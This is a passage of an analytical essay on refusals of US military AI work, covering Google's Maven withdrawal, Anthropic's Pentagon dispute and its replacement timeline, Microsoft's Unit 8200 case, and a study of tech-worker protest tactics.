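Work said, as an illustration and not an estimate, that Maven might save the lives of 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians. His more concrete argument was that three teams of seven analysts, working constantly, could look through only about 15% of the video, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Later at the same conference, Christina Monaco, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, questioned "lives saved" as a measure and asked how many lives one saves by avoiding an action. Andy Kessler's Wall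 Street Journal column *Google's Anti-Pentagon Decision Will Kill More People* (2018) went further than Work, predicting that the withdrawal would make war and civilian deaths more likely.

The most specific accusation concerns a US drone strike that killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021. Kraus quotes a LinkedIn post by a member of the Maven team, who blamed Google's resistance and wrote that the ten "would have been alive" if the effort to put AI on drone feeds "had not been delayed".

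The military did not use Maven in that strike, so the software did not cause the mistake, but that alone doesn't refute the claim, which is about what Maven could have prevented. For it to be true, all of the following would have to hold:

- Google's exit delayed Maven by enough to matter three years later.
- Without the delay, the military would have used Maven on this strike.
- The detection model would have shown the operators something they had missed.
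- They would have believed it and called off the strike.

Each link is doubtful. Google's algorithms stayed in use until Apple's acquisition in early 2020, so any gap after that would have at least two causes. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book, also describes Maven estimating the size of the crowd at the Kabul airfield during the withdrawal. That is a different task from checking a target, but it suggests the military could have used Maven in the city and didn't use it for this strike.

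Accuracy is also a problem, since most of Maven's early detections were wrong. The models had presumably improved by 2021. A model that detects people and vehicles can reveal someone the analysts overlooked, but it still can't determine whether a driver is a militant.

Maven sometimes detected what people had missed. Kraus recounts a live raid in which an algorithm found someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. So better software might have saved the people in Kabul, but the evidence is far too weak to blame Google's employees for their deaths.

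The accusation also conflicts with the substitution argument. If other companies immediately replaced Google with equally good work, its exit caused no delay and no deaths, so anyone who blames the exit for ten deaths must accept that it did much more than shift the work. A critic can consistently say, as Lynch did, that the replacements came but were worse, but that would mean the protest did affect what the military got.

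The activists have the same problem in reverse. Anyone who credits the protest with slowing Maven must also hold it responsible for the results of the delay, including any warnings that came too late and any strikes that didn't happen. In the invented example, 900 hours of video went unscreened, and whether that is good or bad depends on what the military would have done with the footage.

### Worse suppliers and foreign rivals

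Critics also argue that refusal leaves military AI to people with fewer scruples. Gregory Allen made this case in a Nature article, excerpted by CNAS as *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018). He thought military use of AI was as inevitable as military use of electricity had been, and argued that the armed forces would need talented researchers from companies like Google to avoid crossing ethical lines. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also thought it would be better for peace if Google did the work than if traditional contractors did, according to the writer Yasha Levine in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Is Google Really Ending its Military Contracts?*.

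Two episodes give the argument some support. Clarifai's chief executive was willing to sell technology for autonomous weapons soon after Google had ruled out building weapons. According to Kraus, a job applicant told the early Maven team, "I want to reduce the non-American population," and the team celebrated the answer and offered the applicant a job. If conscientious people stay away, fewer people will be there to object to that attitude.

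However, nothing in the public record shows that Clarifai gained work because Google left, and the team that liked the applicant's answer was the one that had brought Google in. As subcontractors, Google's engineers probably could not have restrained the military, especially as their own company later dropped its ban on weapons.

The argument about China came mostly from the Pentagon. Work said that "anything that's going on" in Google's new AI centre in China would be used by the Chinese military. In November 2018 General Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had "a hard time" with companies that shared intellectual property in China and then refused to work for the US military.

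This is a fair charge of inconsistency against Google's management, but it would apply even if Google had never touched Maven, and it doesn't show that leaving helped China. Leaving would have helped China only if the United States fell behind as a result, which again requires the substitutes to have been slower or worse. The charge was also unlikely to persuade the protesters. Kim, the Google organiser, told Tarnoff that many of them came from regions where the American military had been very destructive.

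### Poulson's critique: there was no break

In *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2020), Jack Poulson examined four and a half years of public federal contracts and subcontracts. He found no general split between the tech industry and the military, though the generals and many of the activists had assumed there was one. Among the well-known companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter appeared to be staying out of major military and police contracts. The defence start-ups Palantir and Anduril earned modest sums compared with Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Dell.

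Poulson had to work around poor data. The government records up to three values for a contract: the amount it has legally committed, the value including the options it has taken up, and the maximum if it takes up every option. For the JEDI cloud contract, the original entry showed a commitment of zero and a maximum of $10 billion. Poulson ranked the companies at each agency by all three values and kept each company's best rank. IBM, for example, came 2nd, 3rd and 19th at Customs and Border Protection, so he ranked it 2nd. This method avoids relying on one misleading number, but it tends to make every company look important.

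Subcontracts were even harder to trace. In *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (Stewart, 2020), Poulson called them "purposefully obscured" and said the federal procurement records for Maven did not mention Google. He had found more than 5,000 subcontracts for Microsoft and several hundred each for Amazon and Google, across military, police and other agencies. The counts don't show how many were for ordinary office software and how many were for work like Maven.

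Poulson argues that even Google barely left military work. In his view, it would almost certainly have lost the JEDI contract to Amazon or Microsoft, so withdrawing from the bidding limited the embarrassment. In May 2020 it won a secure cloud contract with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Google's own executives also suggested that the company had barely left. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that in November 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, called the Maven decision a one-time "reset" and added, "We're eager to do more."

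Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, was on stage with Walker. In 2018 Work had hoped that Google's exit was not a "canary in the coal mine". Shanahan now said it was "a little bit of a canary", but he would rather it had happened then than on the verge of a war. He was "very pleased" with what Google had delivered, according to FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven*, and thought the main lesson was to be more open about such projects.

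Poulson concluded that the military and intelligence world had "dramatically overreacted" to one company's decision. He also accused officials of attacking tech companies over their dealings with authoritarian governments only when those companies did little work for the Pentagon.

His findings are awkward for the activists too. If most large tech companies never stopped working for the military, the Pentagon had plenty of potential substitutes, and the work withdrawn in 2018 amounted to little more than one contract at one company. But procurement records list only signed contracts, so they don't show when managers decided not to bid because they expected their engineers to revolt.

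## Later refusals and studies of worker protest

A few later disputes over military work have enough public information to compare them with the 2018 dispute. When they occurred, the Pentagon wanted general-purpose AI as well as detection models.

| Case | Who refused | What they won | Did a substitute appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Several thousand employees, then the company | No renewal, and a ban on weapons work that lasted until 2025 | Yes, several contractors |
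| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Employees, then the company in part | An end to some cloud and AI services | Reportedly Amazon |
| Google and a drone-swarm contest, February 2026 | The company | Google's withdrawal | Google was one of several successful entrants |
| Google and classified AI work, April 2026 | About 1,000 employees | No binding limits | Google signed, so the Pentagon didn't need one |
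| Anthropic and "any lawful use" terms, 2026 | The company | It kept its limits but lost the Pentagon's business | Yes, within months |

### Google's return to military AI

Google's ban on weapons and some surveillance was the broadest result of the 2018 protest. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI division, Google DeepMind, announced the ban's removal with another executive in February 2025. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Hassabis denied having compromised and pointed to "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties". Google had also agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology, but that promise had lapsed too.

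Fourteen months after dropping the ban, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Such terms let the government use a model for anything it considers legal, without limits set by the supplier. When news of the likely deal leaked, nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter, and the total later reached about 1,000, according to Fortune's Beatrice Nolan. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

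The two sides agree in the contract that the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use the government wants.

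OpenAI had signed a similar deal two months earlier. Bullock thought its contract did seem to rule out some kinds of mass surveillance, although the company had published only part of the text. OpenAI had faced a much louder reaction, including staff dissent, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. That pressure may have contributed to the stronger terms. But OpenAI had said publicly that it supported limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it may have wanted them anyway.

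### Why the employees had less leverage

Nearly 4,000 signatures helped to change Google's position in 2018, but about 1,000 did not do so in 2026. Laura Nolan pointed to layoffs, the closure of internal forums, and companies' hope that AI can replace engineers. If the companies are right, engineers are losing the scarcity that the 2018 campaign relied on. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it. Open protest had also become riskier. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

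The product had also changed, which may matter more than the other changes. For Maven, a group of engineers built detection models for one customer and could decline that job. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to a model that Google was developing for everyone. An engineer who wanted no part in its military use would have had to stop working on the company's main AI product.

Refusal had also become riskier for management. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" terms, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, the one leading AI company that refused them. Google could tell its staff that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

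In May 2026, DeepMind's British staff sought stronger leverage by voting to unionise, which no workforce at a leading AI company had done before. They wanted Google to commit to not developing technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refused, they were considering "research strikes", in which staff would continue minor work on Gemini but stop making significant improvements. The tactic suits a general-purpose product because it would affect development of the model itself instead of a single contract.

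Lovely also answers the objection that OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would take over anything Google refused. He argues that workers at those companies have leverage too, and that precedents are powerful. Kim, the Google organiser, made the same argument in 2018. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 OpenAI employees gave it some support in 2026 by signing a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, though both companies still signed with the Pentagon.

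### What remained of 2018

Google still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026 it abruptly withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for developing swarms of voice-controlled autonomous drones, although it had submitted one of the successful entries. Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

Google had dropped its ban on weapons a year earlier, so the ban can't explain the withdrawal. Google was already using ethics review in 2019, and that practice may have outlasted the ban. The official reason may also have been true.

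The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract after protests in 2018. They feared it might sign a new agreement and then back out again. Several prominent Google researchers had just signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which added to the officials' doubts.

This is good evidence that the protest had a lasting effect on Google's reputation as a supplier. The effect on the contract was small, because the two sides reached a deal about six weeks later. Officials who distrust one company can also prefer a more willing one, so the same reputation can lead them to switch suppliers sooner.

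### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief. Turner did not expect ordinary petitions to work and thought Google would hardly notice if 100 research engineers quit. But AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, and Turner set out to persuade one of them.

That person was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought the deal might collapse if Dean told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that he would leave over it. Relying on one person also avoided the risk that management would split a larger group by offering some members a bonus to stay.

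Turner still collected about 250 signatures, but addressed the petition to Dean to show that colleagues would support him. Turner also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight rules, so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. The terms required human control over each use of force and ruled out AI profiling of people the government was not already investigating. A body of seven senior employees would advise on military contracts.

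Dean met Turner for lunch in March but did not take up the suggestion that he lead this body. Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who gave Turner no assessment of it before Google signed the deal. Turner resigned because of the deal and knew of only one other person who did.

The theory remains largely untested. Because the contract has no binding limits, Turner believes that Dean never threatened to leave, but there would be no public record of a private threat. The plan needed someone with great leverage who was willing to risk a career on it. Such people may be rare, since senior people often have the most to lose by leaving.

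### Anthropic's refusal

At Anthropic, management itself refused, so the case tests substitution without the question of whether workers can move their employer. The company had expanded its work for the Pentagon under a July 2025 contract, which barred the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, directed it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, gives the sequence:

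- On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms.
- On 26 February Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk".
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

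Amodei gave employees one reason for the refusal in a leaked memo that Lovely quotes. Near the end of the talks, officials offered to accept the existing terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". The government can legally buy data about Americans' movements and much else, and AI could use it to profile individuals. A promise to use a model only lawfully does not rule this out, so Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law.

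OpenAI announced its agreement on the day of Hegseth's deadline, and by May xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and combatant commanders were also calling small defence AI start-ups.

However, a signed contract did not put a working model into the Maven Smart System (MSS). MSS had relied on Claude for its language features, and one NGA official credited language models with making targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from detection models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of technology, admitted that he couldn't "just turn on a few other models that easily", because integrating software with classified networks takes a lot of work. According to press reports that CSIS cites, the military used Claude through MSS in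 the war with Iran.

### How long the replacement took

On 10 September, about a week after the 180 days ran out, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the same on television on 11 October. He named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the substitutes (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

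The whole replacement therefore took about seven months, and Maven's part took less. Sankar said it had no operational impact. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Both men have an interest in describing the change as painless, and neither gave measurements. Another official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but the official was mainly complaining about features missing from the Pentagon's general AI platform.

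By the net-effect formula, Anthropic withdrew very little work. Claude stayed in use while the Pentagon prepared its replacements, so there was no obvious gap in service. Anthropic did withhold permission for two kinds of use, but Google's contract, at least, has no binding limit on either. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has used any of the substitutes in these ways.

The refusal may even have made the next one harder. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake and now wants several. He gave a commercial reason, that any one supplier may fall behind, but using several models also prevents any single company from delaying the work by refusing. The episode shows that a supplier can have leverage for a few months, and that a customer who notices will try to remove it.

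### The court cases

The courts have not settled whether the government may punish a company in this way. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

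In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, when the request was apparently still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. A win would come too late to keep Claude in Maven, but it would reduce the risk for the next company that refuses a Pentagon demand.

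### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's case involved ordinary cloud storage, which is much easier to replace. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some employees were already protesting against the company's Israeli contracts. On 25 September Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept other business with the ministry.

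The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands soon after the first article appeared, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, replacing Microsoft took days or weeks, compared with months for Claude. The protesters won a partial withdrawal, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the press, since Microsoft acted only after the newspaper's investigation.

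### Abdalla's study of worker protest

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often workers protest or what usually happens when they do. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) sought a broader record by searching American newspapers for coverage of workers at Google and Microsoft. The search produced 11,859 articles. Two people narrowed these to 1,201 by title, read those in full and kept 154, which described 153 separate actions.

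Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, around the time of the Maven protest, and then declined. Google's workers were more active than Microsoft's. Leaks and quiet internal protests such as petitions each made up 22% of the total, and lawsuits made up 16%.

Most of the actions were unrelated to military work. Working conditions were the most common cause, with 43 actions, while the war in Gaza, other support for Palestinians and general opposition to war together accounted for 22. At most seven of those 22 were general anti-war actions, since pro-Palestinian ones were more than twice as common. Protests like the one over Maven were therefore rare even at these two companies.

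Abdalla suggests that recent efforts have been less successful partly because employers have adapted. Employers retaliate more often, and some contracts now bar the company from cancelling under pressure from its workers. Such a clause would have made little difference to Maven, since Google let that contract run to its end, but it would block the immediate cancellation that the 2018 letter demanded.

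The study also asked activists which tactics they thought worked. The raters were current or recently departed employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests themselves, and only five completed a full set of ratings. They saw 37 kinds of action in groups of four, and chose the one with the most impact and the one with the least in each group. The score is simple:

**Score = share of times chosen as most effective − share of times chosen as least effective**

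In an invented example, an action appears 40 times, and the raters choose it as most effective 20 times and least effective four times. Its score is 20/40 − 4/40 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. The raters scored each action's risk to the worker in the same way.

Among protests, the raters judged strikes and disruptive workplace protests the most effective and the most dangerous, well above passive methods such as petitions. They thought resigning publicly or with an internal protest achieved much more than leaving quietly, for only a little more risk. Organising colleagues scored well in general but only moderately when the need was urgent. By these ratings, the most common tactics are among the weaker ones, except for leaks, which the raters considered effective.

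The press figures have serious gaps. Editors decide which protests to cover, so the peak may partly reflect how interested newspapers were in dissent at tech companies. Only about 40% of the actions also appeared in an existing database of collective action by tech workers, though the two sources show a similar trend. The search ended in March 2025, before Microsoft's decision and all the disputes of 2026.

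The ratings are opinions. Abdalla split the answers in half, and the rankings from the two halves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.92. This shows the raters were consistent, but a small group of activists can consistently overestimate the tactics that took the most courage. To find out what works, someone would have to trace what happened after each of the 153 actions, including whether another supplier took over the work.
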